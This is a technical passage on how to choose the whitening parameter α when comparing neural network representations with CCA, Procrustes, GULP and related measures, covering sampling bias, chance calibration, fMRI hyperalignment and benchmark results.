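*Contravariance Theory* also shows that one network can predict another perfectly by ridge regression while their CKA tends to zero. The networks with exchanged sizes are an example if the ridge penalty is negligible. Each is a linear transformation of the other, and if the singular values are s and 1, their CKA is 2s²/(s⁴ + 1), which tends to zero as s grows.

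The bounds imply that if the distance between two networks is small at some α, ridge decoders with the matching penalty will make similar predictions from both, but a large distance doesn't mean that the decoders will disagree much on any particular target.

### Converting λ into α

The conversion depends on how the researcher has scaled the activations. The ridge formula adds k = α/(1 − α) to each squared singular value, and the decoder adds λ to each variance. This gives

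- λ = α/(1 − α) if the formula uses the covariance matrix,
- mλ = α/(1 − α) if it uses XᵀX without dividing by the number of inputs.

Scaling each matrix to norm √p, as recommended earlier, makes the squared singular values average 1. GULP makes the variances add up to 1, so its variances are smaller by a factor of p. A GULP penalty then corresponds to

pλ = α/(1 − α), or α = pλ/(1 + pλ)

The table converts four values of λ from the GULP experiments. The first two columns of α are for a total variance of 1.

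| λ | α, covariance matrix | α, XᵀX with 10,000 inputs | α, norm √p with p = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000001 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0099 |
| 10⁻² | 0.0099 | 0.990 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.990 |

Suppose an experimenter trains ridge decoders on 5,000 labeled inputs, using 100-dimensional activations with a total variance of 20. The software minimizes the sum of squared errors plus 1,000 times the squared size of the weights. Dividing by the number of inputs gives λ = 1,000/5,000 = 0.2. Dividing by the total variance gives 0.01 on GULP's scale, and multiplying by 100 dimensions gives k = 1. The matching value is α = 0.5. (In the Python library scikit-learn, the ridge penalty also multiplies a sum of squared errors, and its name is alpha.)

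The blend formula in netrep has no matching α. Any whitening formula corresponds to some penalty G in the scheme of Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, which penalizes weight along a direction by a factor of 1/g(s)², where g(s) is the formula's multiplier. For the ridge formula this factor is (1 − α)s² + α, which never falls below α. For the blend it is s²/(αs + 1 − α)², which goes to zero with s. At α = 0.5 and s = 0.01, the factor is 0.5 under ridge, 0.01 under the power formula and 0.0004 under the blend. The blend therefore corresponds to a decoder that can put huge weights on near-zero directions with almost no penalty, which a ridge penalty is meant to prevent. A netrep user who accepts the decoder argument can apply the ridge formula first and then call LinearMetric with α = 1.

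### What the GULP experiments found

The most direct test used 37 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Boix-Adserà and colleagues labeled 5,000 images with random numbers, trained a ridge decoder on each network, and measured how much each pair of decoders disagreed on 3,000 other images. They then ranked the 666 pairs by this disagreement and by several distances computed from 10,000 images. At every ridge penalty they tried, GULP with λ set to that penalty matched the disagreement ranking best.

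The good match confirms the formula more than it tests its usefulness. It was almost certain because, with random labels, the expected squared disagreement is the squared GULP distance divided by the number of labeled images, apart from sampling error.

A second test used a real target, the age of the person in a face photo. For decoders with λ = 1 and λ = 10⁻⁶, GULP with the same λ predicted disagreements far better than the older distances did. For decoders with λ = 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², the best GULP setting was λ = 10⁻², which did about as well as CKA and Procrustes distance. Matching the penalty therefore helped on a real task too, though less reliably. These results come from a single run.

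GULP did no better than the other distances when ridge regression was replaced with logistic regression, which predicts a category. This is a serious restriction because many researchers use logistic regression to decode categories.

In other experiments, λ changed which differences between networks stood out. These experiments used 400 small networks trained on handwritten digits, with ten widths, ten depths and four random starts for each combination. At λ = 10⁻⁶, GULP arranged the networks mainly by the number of independent directions in their last hidden layer. The formula makes this unavoidable, because at λ = 0 a network with 1,000 independent directions is at a distance of at least √900 = 30 from one with 100, even if the first contains a copy of the second. At λ = 10⁻², the networks grouped by depth, and wide networks of the same depth looked alike. At λ = 1, the results resembled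 those from CKA.

Sixteen copies of an image classifier, trained from different random starts, moved steadily closer to each other during training when the distance was measured with a large λ. A small λ made differences in the middle of training more visible. In ten copies of the language model BERT, the early layers grouped together across copies when λ was small, but the later ones stayed far apart. When λ was large, the later layers grouped together as well.

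No single λ was best in the tests with BERT, which suggests choosing λ to suit the purpose. Large values tracked how well a layer's activations supported new language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Small values better tracked differences in accuracy on a set of sentences where superficial reading strategies fail.

A small λ also requires more data. The researchers' worst-case bound on the sampling error of d² grows as 1/λ³, so lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the bound 1,000 times as large. The estimates were much more accurate in practice, and those from two independent samples of 2,000 images or more agreed with an average relative error below 2%.

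### When the decoder is known

The argument is strongest when the researcher has a fixed kind of decoder and many possible targets. For example, a laboratory might always decode brain recordings using ridge regression with the same penalty, or a company might plan to train ridge models on an image network's features for unknown future tasks. Either could convert its penalty into α, which would give it a reason for the choice. GULP is the more natural distance for them, though, because it directly measures how much decoders disagree.

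If the target is also known, a general distance is less necessary, because the researcher can train the decoder on each network and compare the predictions. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams suggest this when a comparison tests a specific hypothesis, using the inner product of the two networks' predictions for that target.

Later layers of the same network are a harder case because the next layer's weights need not be the ridge solution for any target. That layer is a set of linear decoders followed by a nonlinear function, and training often includes weight decay, which penalizes squared weights as ridge regression does. But its weights were trained for one task, together with all the other layers. Checking directly how strongly those weights draw on the small directions is more informative.

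### When it is not

If the decoder is unknown, this argument replaces the choice of α with a choice of λ. There is still no default value, but λ is easier to think about because it is the variance at which a decoder recovers half of a signal.

The average over targets also assumes that target values are uncorrelated, so two nearly identical photos get unrelated labels, which hardly any real task would require. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams show how to use smoother targets instead, which give similar inputs similar values, but leave a full study to later work. With smooth targets, the response patterns no longer count equally even at λ = 0. If the small directions mostly carry abrupt differences between similar inputs, they are less useful to a decoder for realistic tasks than the standard average implies.

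Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur (2025), in *Uniform Kernel Prober*, remove the restriction to linear decoders by extending GULP to kernel ridge regression, which can fit curved relationships. The user then has to choose a kernel as well as λ. The kernel is a function that scores how similar two activation vectors are, and it determines which transformations the distance ignores. Their distance has the same worst-case problem, because they define it as a largest disagreement and compute it with the corresponding formula.

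Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, build their theory around the dependence on the decoder. They measure how much information about a target a given class of predictors can extract from each network. Two networks may differ for a restricted class and be identical for a more flexible one. The networks with exchanged sizes are an example, since they are far apart for a decoder with a strong penalty on its weights and equivalent for one with no penalty. On this view, a similarity score is incomplete without a stated class of decoders. This supports interpreting α as an assumption about the decoder and counts against any universal value.

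Almudévar and Ortega also identify two problems that no choice of α can fix. First, similar representations perform similarly on every task, but representations can perform similarly without being similar, because two networks can keep the same information about a task while discarding different irrelevant details. Two networks can therefore perform equally well even if the distance between their representations is large at every α. Second, one representation may contain everything needed to compute another without the reverse being true. A layer's input always contains what is needed to produce its output, but the output may have lost information that the input had. A symmetric distance gives the same number for both directions, so they recommend testing each direction separately and taking the lower score.

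Choosing ridge regression may not fix the penalty λ, because the best λ depends on the number of labeled examples. If the true weights are random and independent with equal variance, the λ with the lowest expected error is the noise variance divided by the number of examples times the variance of the weights. Increasing the number of labeled examples from 100 to 10,000 then divides λ by 100. With 100-dimensional activations scaled to norm √p, that could move the matching α from 0.5 to 0.01 for the same two networks.

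## Choosing α from the data

A researcher with no particular decoder in mind cannot choose α from the activations alone. The number of inputs limits how small α can be, because a trustworthy distance usually requires more inputs as α approaches 0. Within that limit, the distances cannot settle the choice because they measure something different at each α. The researcher also needs a fact about the networks, known from another source, that a good distance should reproduce.

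### Why whitening needs more inputs

Suppose two networks have nothing in common. Their true similarity is zero at every α, but the similarity computed from m inputs is positive because the alignment picks the rotation that maximizes chance correlations.

Shuffling the inputs of one network shows how large this effect is. Averaged over all shuffles, the squared singular values of AᵀB, divided by ‖A‖² ‖B‖², sum to exactly 1/(m − 1) for any activations and any α. But the shape metric sums the singular values without squaring them, so its chance level depends on how many directions this total is spread across. The chance level is roughly 1/√m if one direction has nearly all the variance, and up to √n times as large if n directions have equal variance.

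Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, work out the second case. If two unrelated networks each have n uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and there are many more inputs than neurons, the sum of singular values they derive gives a chance similarity of

(8/3π) √(n/m) ≈ 0.85 √(n/m)

Whitening moves every network toward this case by giving all directions the same variance. The networks in the earlier example had 100 neurons, with a standard deviation of 1 in ten directions and 0.001 in the other 90. If such networks shared nothing, chance alone would still produce some similarity. The table gives its average for large networks with normally distributed activations.

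| Inputs | Procrustes similarity (α = 1) | Mean canonical correlation (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 400 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 150 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 101 | 0.27 | 1 |

The last row follows from counting dimensions. Centered responses to 101 inputs lie in a 100-dimensional space, and each network's 100 neurons span all of it, so every canonical correlation is 1. With 150 inputs, the space has 149 dimensions, so the two networks' 100-dimensional subspaces overlap in at least 51 dimensions, and at least 51 canonical correlations are 1.

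In simulations with unrelated random data, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also reports that the mean canonical correlation peaks when the number of neurons is close to the number of inputs. With more neurons, the mean falls because it includes directions with no variance. The shape angle divides by the norms rather than the number of directions, so at α = 0 it stays at zero for any two networks with as many independent directions as the inputs allow.

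For metrics between CCA and Procrustes distance, the formula matters as much as α. At α = 0.5, the blend gives most of the variance to the 90 tiny directions, so it needs nearly as many inputs as CCA. Ridge gives those directions almost no variance, so it needs hardly more inputs than Procrustes distance.

The number of rows in the activation matrix can also overstate the number of independent inputs. After smoothing, the 1,600 film frames in the mouse recordings contain only about as many independent patterns as each region has principal directions. Any two regions would therefore span almost the same space, and full whitening would probably make them all look nearly identical. In a convolutional layer, rows from neighboring positions in the same image are also far from independent.

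### The experiment with two CIFAR-10 networks

Williams and colleagues tested the effect of sample size on two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled images. They took activations from the last layer before average pooling and recomputed the distance with growing numbers of inputs, repeating each calculation on shuffled data to see how much it varied. They compared four kinds of alignment: reordering neurons, rotation, partial whitening with α = 0.5, and full whitening. The distance with full whitening needed more inputs per neuron to settle than the distances with stricter alignments.

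A second comparison kept the rotations but changed the shape of the matrix. When every channel at every position was a separate column, the distance was still rising at 10,000 images, the whole test set. It approached its final value sooner when each position was a separate row, which leaves far fewer columns.

The researchers explain both results by saying that a more flexible alignment can overfit a small sample. That accounts for the difference between reordering and rotation, but not for any difference between α = 0.5 and α = 1, which allow the same rotations and give distances with the same invariances. Those two settings differ in how evenly the variance is spread. The α = 0.5 curve is also hard to interpret because, as noted earlier, the published formula whitens less as inputs are added. The experiment covers only one pair of networks, so it supports the ordering of the methods better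 than any rule about how many inputs per neuron are enough.

### Bias and variance of the estimates

Pospisil and colleagues studied the error, though only for distances without whitening. The usual estimate, computed directly from the sample, has low variance but makes dissimilar networks look too similar. For n neurons and m inputs, the researchers prove that the error in the squared distance per neuron scales at worst roughly as n/√m, and they construct a case where it scales as √(n/m). At either rate, halving the error takes four times as many inputs. Doubling the number of neurons takes between two and four times as many inputs to keep the error the same.

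They also propose a less biased estimator. The sum of singular values is hard to estimate because chance correlations bias it upward. Sums of even powers of the singular values can be estimated without bias by multiplying contributions from different inputs, so that chance correlations cancel. The new estimator approximates the sum of singular values with a weighted combination of these estimates. Adding higher powers reduces the bias but raises the variance, and the user sets the largest acceptable bias.

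The researchers tested the new estimate on recordings from mouse visual cortex, starting with pairs whose similarity was known. Two groups of 40 neurons recorded with different sets of 400 images must have a similarity of zero. The usual estimate was well above zero, while the new one was close to it. For a similarity of one, they compared the same 40 neurons across two showings of the same images. The usual estimate was right, but the new one was too low, and its confidence interval covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. For two different groups of neurons recorded with the same images, the new estimate was about 0.5. Its interval again covered almost the whole range with 400 images, and still ran from about 0.25 to 0.75 with all 2,800.

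To measure the bias of the usual estimate, the researchers compared 100 randomly chosen neurons from each of two ResNet-50 image classifiers and took the similarity over 432,064 images as the truth. With few images, the estimate was up to three times too high.

The bias also varied between sets of neurons. Across 1,000 random choices of 100 neurons, with 50 images each, it tended to be smaller when the variance was spread over more directions (a correlation of −0.31). We would expect the opposite from the chance formula for unrelated networks. Perhaps this is because the true similarity, which affects the bias, also varied between the sets. Two groups of networks can appear to differ in similarity when they differ only in how their variance is distributed. Changing α redistributes the variance in every network, so it changes the bias along with the distance.

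The less biased estimator does not directly apply to partly whitened activations. It relies on different inputs being independent, and a whitening matrix computed from all inputs makes the whitened activations depend on one another. A researcher with plenty of data can compute the whitening matrices on one set of inputs, hold them fixed and apply the estimator to another set.

### Calibrating similarity against chance

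*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* measures the chance level instead of deriving it. The procedure shuffles the rows of one activation matrix, which destroys the match between inputs but keeps everything else about both networks, and recomputes the similarity at least 200 times. Let t be the 95th percentile of the results, with the original similarity r included among them. The calibrated similarity is

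(r − t)/(1 − t), or zero if r is below t

so perfect similarity remains 1 and anything typical of chance becomes 0.

Shuffling rows leaves YᵀY unchanged, so each network needs whitening only once per α. Every shuffle still requires recomputing AᵀB and its singular values.

The correction can change a conclusion. The paper re-examines a reported trend in which more capable language models have representations more similar to those of vision models. It uses 1,024 pairs of images and texts, fewer than the number of neurons in many layers. Across 12 language models and 4 vision models, calibration reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models, measured by Procrustes distance, from 0.89 to 0.39. With a measure based only on which inputs are nearest neighbors, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Much of the trend in Procrustes distance therefore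 came from larger models having a higher chance level.

Part of that chance level arose because the original analysis kept the highest similarity over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. The remedy is to run the same search on the shuffled data, with one shuffle applied to all layers at once. If a researcher also tries several values of α and keeps the one with the highest similarity, that search should be repeated on the shuffled data too.

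Shuffling is valid only if the inputs are interchangeable, and film frames are not, because each resembles the next. Shuffling individual frames would break up the slow changes that produce most chance similarity, so the estimated chance level would be too low. Shifting one recording in time by a random amount and wrapping its end around to the beginning keeps most of the slow changes intact.

Calibrated similarities are also unsuitable for computing distances, because the resulting angles can violate the triangle inequality. For the three one-neuron networks whose responses lie at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, with t = 0.2 for each pair, calibration lowers the two similarities of 0.866 to 0.83 and the similarity of 0.5 to 0.375. The corresponding angles are 33.6, 33.6 and 68.0 degrees, and the largest exceeds the sum of the other two. It is safer to calculate distances in the usual way and use calibration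 to check whether they are distinguishable from chance at the chosen α.

### Fitting on some inputs and scoring on others

Another way to expose overfitting is to fit the whitening and the rotation on some inputs and score them on others, as netrep allows. The held-out angle involves no new alignment, so chance correlations in the training inputs no longer help. (As shown earlier, such distances can violate the triangle inequality.)

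At α = 1, the training and held-out similarities bracket the true similarity on average. The training similarity is too high because the rotation fits noise in the training sample, and the held-out similarity is too low because that rotation is not quite the best one for inputs in general. For two unrelated networks with 100 equally variable neurons and 1,000 training inputs, the average training similarity is 0.27 and the average held-out similarity is zero. Below α = 1, the whitening matrices also contain sampling error, so these bounds are only approximate.

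A wide gap between the two scores means that there are too few inputs for that α, and is a good reason to rule it out. But choosing the α with the smallest held-out distance would be a mistake, because that α may ignore the way in which the networks differ. This happens with the four-input networks, even though they involve no sampling error. Minimizing the distance would select α = 1 for the original network and the one that shares only its large pattern, and α = 0 for the original and the one with exchanged sizes.

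The problem remains if the researcher must use one α for the whole collection. Suppose every network responds strongly to the overall brightness of an image and differs from the others in everything else. Brightness then dominates the variance, and α = 1 gives small held-out distances between all pairs of networks. These distances would be small because the networks share a response to brightness, which is no reason for the researcher to ignore the other differences.

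### Penalties in regularized CCA

Choosing the penalty is a better-defined problem when researchers use regularized CCA for its original purpose, finding correlated directions in two data sets. Bilenko and Gallant (2016) present *Pyrcca*, a Python package for this kind of analysis, and apply it to brain scans of people watching films. A common method is to compute the directions on training data with several penalties and keep the penalty whose directions are most correlated on held-out data.

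Choosing the penalty by held-out correlation is valid because the score means the same thing at every penalty. The penalty affects which directions the method finds, but the score is an ordinary correlation with no whitening. The target is therefore fixed, and the penalty only controls the noise in estimating it. As the number of inputs grows, the best penalty per input shrinks toward zero.

The same method suits a researcher who has already decided on a linearly invariant distance and wants α above 0 only for stability. The penalty is needed because, without it, unrelated networks with 100 neurons each and 150 inputs have at least 51 perfect canonical correlations, in directions that depend entirely on the sample and would change with another 150 inputs. But if α is supposed to express how much the low-variance directions matter, the researcher cannot use held-out correlation to choose it,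 because doing so already assumes that variance should not count.

Kornblith and colleagues avoided cross-validation partly because of the computation it requires. For shape metrics, the amount of computation depends on the size of the collection. Testing seven values of α with five ways of dividing the inputs takes 35 alignments per pair. The 48 mouse brain regions therefore need 39,480 alignments of 100 × 100 matrices, which is a small job. A collection of 2,000 networks needs about 70 million, so a researcher would do better to choose α on a random subset of 50 networks, which has only 1,225 pairs.

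### Criteria from outside the distance

Choosing α requires a score that has the same meaning at every α and depends on something other than the distances. One option is to test how often the nearest neighbor of an item is its known match. If ten people have each had two scanning sessions, the nearest neighbor of every session should be the same person's other session. Random guessing would be right 1 time in 19 on average. The fraction of correct matches can be compared between any two values of α because it depends only on which distance is smallest, not on the units of the distance. For trained networks, the matched items could be copies of one architecture trained from different random initial weights.

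The four-input example shows how such a criterion narrows the range of α. The original network's nearest neighbor depends on the ratio between the large and the small direction after whitening. It is the network with exchanged sizes when the ratio is below 2, and the network that shares only the original's large pattern when the ratio is above 2. The ratio reaches 2 at α = 0.11 under the blend, 0.30 under the power formula and 0.76 under ridge. Someone who knows from another source that the original and the exchanged network belong together can rule out every α above the value for their formula, but the criterion does not help them choose among the values below it.

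Classification across subjects is a stricter test. The researcher aligns the activations of several people or networks, trains a classifier on some of them and measures its accuracy on another. High accuracy requires the alignment to put responses to the same kind of stimulus in the same place, including responses to stimuli that were not used to fit the alignment.

Agreement between repeated measurements is the easiest criterion to apply and to misuse. The researcher computes all pairwise distances twice, from separate inputs or separate repetitions, and correlates the two sets. A distance that fails this test is useless, but a distance can pass it for bad reasons. With zero-padding, for example, CCA angles can mostly reflect differences in width, and the resulting distances would agree almost perfectly between halves of the data. Bias from small samples also repeats, because both halves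 contain the same number of inputs. Agreement can therefore rule out an α that makes the distance too noisy, but the α with the highest agreement may give a distance that measures the least interesting property.

Researchers should also not choose α by how well the distances support the claim they want to test. If they tune α until brain regions cluster by anatomy, the resulting clusters provide very little evidence that the regions are organized that way.

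### Regularized hyperalignment in brain imaging

Nine years before Williams and colleagues introduced their metrics, brain imaging researchers tested the compromise between CCA and Procrustes alignment against an outside criterion. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. If several people watch the same film, each person's data form an activation matrix with one row per time point and one column per voxel. Like neurons in two networks, voxels do not correspond exactly from one person to another, even after researchers align the brains anatomically.

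Hyperalignment uses Procrustes rotations to align different people's fMRI data. It averages their matrices, rotates each one toward the average, recomputes the average and repeats. Xu, Lorbert and colleagues (2012), in *Regularized hyperalignment of multi-set fMRI data*, relate this method to CCA through the singular value decomposition, explain why the two can perform differently, and add a regularization parameter that interpolates between them. In their experiment, which used other people's data to help classify one person's brain activity, regularization improved performance.

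Two members of the same group, Lorbert and Ramadge, in *Kernel Hyperalignment*, extended the method to many more voxels and to nonlinear features. Their constraint on each person's transformation R is

Rᵀ(αI + βXᵀX)R = I

With β = 1 − α, as in their comparison of different values, this is the constraint behind the ridge formula. α also runs in the same direction, from close to 0 for CCA to 1 for Procrustes alignment.

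Ten people watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in the scanner. In a separate experiment, they looked at pictures of female faces, male faces, monkeys, houses, chairs, shoes and dogs. Lorbert and Ramadge fitted the alignment on 400 time points from the film, applied it to the 560 labeled responses from the picture experiment, and trained a classifier to distinguish the seven categories. Chance accuracy is 14.3%. The table gives the accuracies at α = 1 with ordinary linear features.

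| Region | Voxels per hemisphere | Across people, anatomical alignment | Across people, hyperalignment | Within one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventral temporal cortex | 2,997 | 35.7% | 48.6% | 42.7% |
| Entire cortex | 133,590 | 34.6% | 36.3% | 26.8% |

In ventral temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects, hyperalignment added 72 correct answers out of 560 and did better than classifiers trained on the same person's data. Adding products of pairs of voxels to the features gave ten more correct answers, raising accuracy to 50.4%. Over the entire cortex, hyperalignment added nine correct answers, which could easily be chance. Lorbert and Ramadge attribute the smaller gain to the larger number of noisy voxels.

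Lorbert and Ramadge then varied α from near 0 to 1, for both regions and four kinds of features. In each case α = 1 gave accuracy at or near the highest, so they found little reason to move away from plain rotation. Xu and colleagues, a team that overlapped with theirs, used the same type of criterion but found a benefit from a compromise between CCA and rotation.

The small number of time points may explain part of the second result. With 2,997 voxels and only 400 time points, full whitening gives every person a matrix that spans all possible response patterns. Near α = 0, any two people's film responses therefore match almost perfectly, and they would do so even if one person's recording were scrambled. The film responses therefore barely constrain the alignment.

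The spacing of the α values could also matter. If each voxel had a variance of 1, the squared singular values would average about 3,000. The ridge formula adds k = α/(1 − α) to them, which is only 9 at α = 0.9 and does not reach 3,000 until α = 0.9997. With this scaling, evenly spaced values of α would test nearly full whitening many times and then no whitening, so they could miss a good compromise in between.

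Small differences in accuracy would be hard to interpret even with better spacing. For 560 independent answers and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, and it is probably larger here because the answers come from only ten people. If seven values of α were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would still be almost three points above the true accuracy on average.

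### Picking one α for the whole collection

The following procedure uses an outside criterion without letting it contaminate the final comparison.

1. Set aside the inputs for the final comparison before computing any distances. Keep related inputs together, such as frames from one scene or repetitions of one image, so that near-copies do not end up on both sides. If there are enough networks or subjects, set some of those aside too.
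2. Choose the formula, the number of dimensions and the normalization, as described earlier, and write down the criterion and the values of α to try. Without a fixed scale, an α selected on 500 inputs would mean something else on 5,000.
3. Divide the remaining inputs into training and held-out parts. For each α, fit the whitening and alignment on the training part with that same α for every network, since an α that varied by pair would break the triangle inequality. Compute the criterion on the held-out part, then repeat with other divisions and average.
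4. Shuffle the inputs and repeat the calculation to get the chance level at each α. Discard values at which the criterion or the similarities are no better than chance.
5. Estimate the standard error of the criterion by leaving out whole subjects or networks in turn. Pairs are not independent, because each network appears in many of them.
6. Among the values within one standard error of the best, take the largest α. It usually relies least on poorly estimated directions, and statisticians often use the same rule to choose the simplest adequate model. If the criterion hardly varies with α, this rule leads to α = 1.
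7. Fix that α and compute the distances on the inputs set aside at the start. Report the criterion on these inputs as well, because its value in the selection data is the best of several tries and therefore too optimistic.

The selection and final sets should have similar numbers of inputs. Whitening is noisy on a small selection set, which favors a large α, but a smaller α might have worked on a final set ten times as large.

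## What benchmark tests say about counting low-variance directions

Several groups have used outside criteria of this kind to test measures with and without whitening. The measures without whitening mostly do better, but fully whitened measures do better on some tests, and some of their worst failures may come from having too few inputs or from comparing layers of different widths. None of these benchmarks includes a shape distance with α between 0 and 1.

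### Matching layers across networks

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a check for similarity measures in 2019. If two networks differ only in their random starting weights, each layer of one should resemble the layer at the same depth in the other more than it resembles any other layer. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each measure gave the matching layer the highest similarity. Guessing among the nine layers they compared would succeed about 11% of the time.

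| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1.4% |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA (mean correlation) | 9.9% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| CKA (linear) | 99.3% |

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is the weighted average of canonical correlations that Morcos and colleagues used. Linear regression in effect whitens one network's activations but not the other's, and its score falls between those of the whitened and unwhitened measures. The test did not include Procrustes distance, so CKA has to serve as the unwhitened measure.

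Whitening may not be the only cause of the gap. If every channel at every position counts as a neuron, the first layer of these networks has 16,384 neurons and the last pooled layer has 64. With 50,000 training images, 16,384 directions can reproduce about a third of the variance of any unrelated response pattern by chance, while 64 directions can reproduce almost none. A wide early layer can therefore look like the best match for a narrow late one.

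Kornblith and colleagues also ran the test on Transformers trained to translate English into German, whose 12 sublayers all have the same width. The inputs were 75,804 words and word pieces. Mean squared canonical correlation identified the right sublayer 88% to 95% of the time, depending on where in the sublayer they recorded the activations, compared with 74% to 96% for CKA. A measure can evidently match layers despite full whitening, at least when widths are equal and inputs are plentiful.

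Whitening did discard useful information in the Transformers. Each sublayer contains a step that multiplies every channel by its own learned constant. CCA is unaffected by this scaling, so its accuracy was 88% both before and after the step. CKA's accuracy rose from 79% to 96%, so the relative sizes of the channels helped identify the sublayer.

### SVCCA and PWCCA as compromises

SVCCA and PWCCA were meant to stop low-variance directions from dominating CCA, but neither helped much in the convolutional networks. Kornblith and colleagues tried several cutoffs for SVCCA besides the usual 99% of variance, and none revealed the layer structure.

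SVCCA is in effect a form of whitening that scales directions above its variance cutoff to size 1 and the rest to size 0. A direction just above the cutoff in one network and just below it in another therefore counts fully in the first and not at all in the second. Ridge whitening replaces this sharp step with a gradual transition around its constant k.

PWCCA whitens completely, finds the canonical correlations, and only then brings variance back in. Its weight for the i-th correlation is

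wᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|

where hᵢ is the response pattern of the i-th canonical direction in the first network, scaled to length one, and xⱼ is the response of neuron j. In partial whitening, variance also influences the alignment itself. In PWCCA it cannot, because the pairs of directions are already fixed when the weights come in.

The table shows these measures for the four-input example. The entries are similarities, so 1 is a perfect match. The power formula uses α = 0.5.

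| Second network | Procrustes | Mean canonical correlation | SVCCA | PWCCA | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only the large pattern | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Shares only the small pattern | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Shares both, with sizes exchanged | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |

PWCCA and the power formula agree in the first two rows because both weight a pattern by its standard deviation. They differ in the last row, where every canonical correlation is 1, so PWCCA's average is 1 under any weighting. Changing the sizes of shared patterns therefore affects the result of partial whitening but not that of PWCCA.

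PWCCA also depends on how a direction's variance is spread across neurons. A direction spread evenly over 100 neurons gets ten times the weight of a direction with the same variance confined to one neuron, so rotating a network's activations can change its score. Squaring both the correlations and the inner products in the weights removes this dependence. The result is the share of variance that linear regression explains, as Kornblith and colleagues show.

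### Removing the smallest components

Depth is only a rough guide to what a layer does. In 2021, *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* judged similarity measures by function instead. The researchers deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest, and measured how well a linear classifier could still tell positive from negative film reviews. They noted when each measure placed the reduced layer farther from the original than two separately trained copies of BERT are from each other.

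| Measure | Share of components deleted | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The classifier started at 80%, and guessing gives 50%. CKA therefore registered the damage only after most of the useful information was gone.

The order follows largely from the algebra. When a layer is compared with a reduced copy of itself, the cosine of the shape angle is

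√( sum of f(s)² over the remaining directions / sum of f(s)² over all directions )

With no whitening (α = 1), the fraction is the share of variance that remains, and with full whitening (α = 0), it is the share of directions that remain. If the smaller half of the directions holds 1% of the variance, deleting it gives a cosine of 0.995 at α = 1 and 0.71 at α = 0. Under the power formula, the same expression holds at every α, so partial whitening gives a cosine between these two values. The algebra does not give the distance between separately trained copies, which also changes with α.

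In a fuller test, the researchers deleted between 0 and 767 of the 768 components in ten copies of BERT with different random starts. They ranked the results by distance from the most accurate one and compared this ranking with the loss of accuracy. Averaged over five layers, the rank correlation was 0.87 for PWCCA and 0.86 for Procrustes distance. It was 0.75 for both CKA, which nearly ignores low-variance directions, and the mean canonical correlation, which counts all directions equally.

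When the models differed in layer depth and random start, with no deletions, PWCCA did worst. Its rank correlations with accuracy on two language tasks were 0.76 and 0.83, against 0.86 and 0.89 for Procrustes distance and 0.88 and 0.91 for CKA. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one BERT was farther from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. (The appendix also lists plain CCA for this test, but with p-values of 1 beside correlations of 0.85, so I would not rely on those figures.)

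### Copies that share a pretrained model

Full whitening did best on 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, differing only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. The copies were trained to judge whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first. They were about equally good on ordinary pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on a set of pairs where the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it.

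The researchers measured distances on ordinary pairs only and checked how well they tracked the differences in accuracy on the difficult ones.

| Rank correlation | Mean canonical correlation | PWCCA | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 12 layers | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Last layer | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.19 |

In layers 8 to 12, PWCCA's advantage over Procrustes distance was statistically significant. Low-variance directions near the output carried information about how these models would behave.

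Whitening may have helped here and hurt in the depth test because all 100 copies inherited the same small directions from pretraining. A change in one of those directions was therefore more likely to come from what the model had learned since. Separately pretrained models have no small directions in common. PWCCA lost its lead in a further test that varied the seeds of both pretraining and later training, but this is weak support for the explanation because every measure did badly. The rank correlations were 0.20 to 0.24 on sentence pairs with antonyms and 0.03 to 0.12 on pairs that require reasoning about numbers.

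### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) applies six tests to 24 similarity measures, using 14 architectures for graphs, language and images. Two tests check whether similarity tracks differences in accuracy or in individual outputs among models that differ only in random seed. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of models trained with different amounts of label noise, misleading shortcut features or data augmentation. The last checks whether layers score as less similar the farther apart they are.

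The benchmark's shape metric has α = 1. The benchmark also includes a fully whitened measure, GULP at λ = 0, which ranks pairs of full-rank networks of equal width exactly as the mean squared canonical correlation does.

The table gives the published example results for a graph network on 10,000 nodes and then for an image classifier on 5,000 images. The three middle rows show the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect separation, and the other rows show rank correlations.

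| Test | Procrustes | GULP, λ = 0 | PWCCA | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 / 0.21 | −0.27 / 0.02 | −0.05 / −0.02 | 0.01 / 0.29 |
| Outputs | 0.63 / 0.24 | 0.38 / 0.07 | 0.38 / 0.13 | 0.23 / 0.21 |
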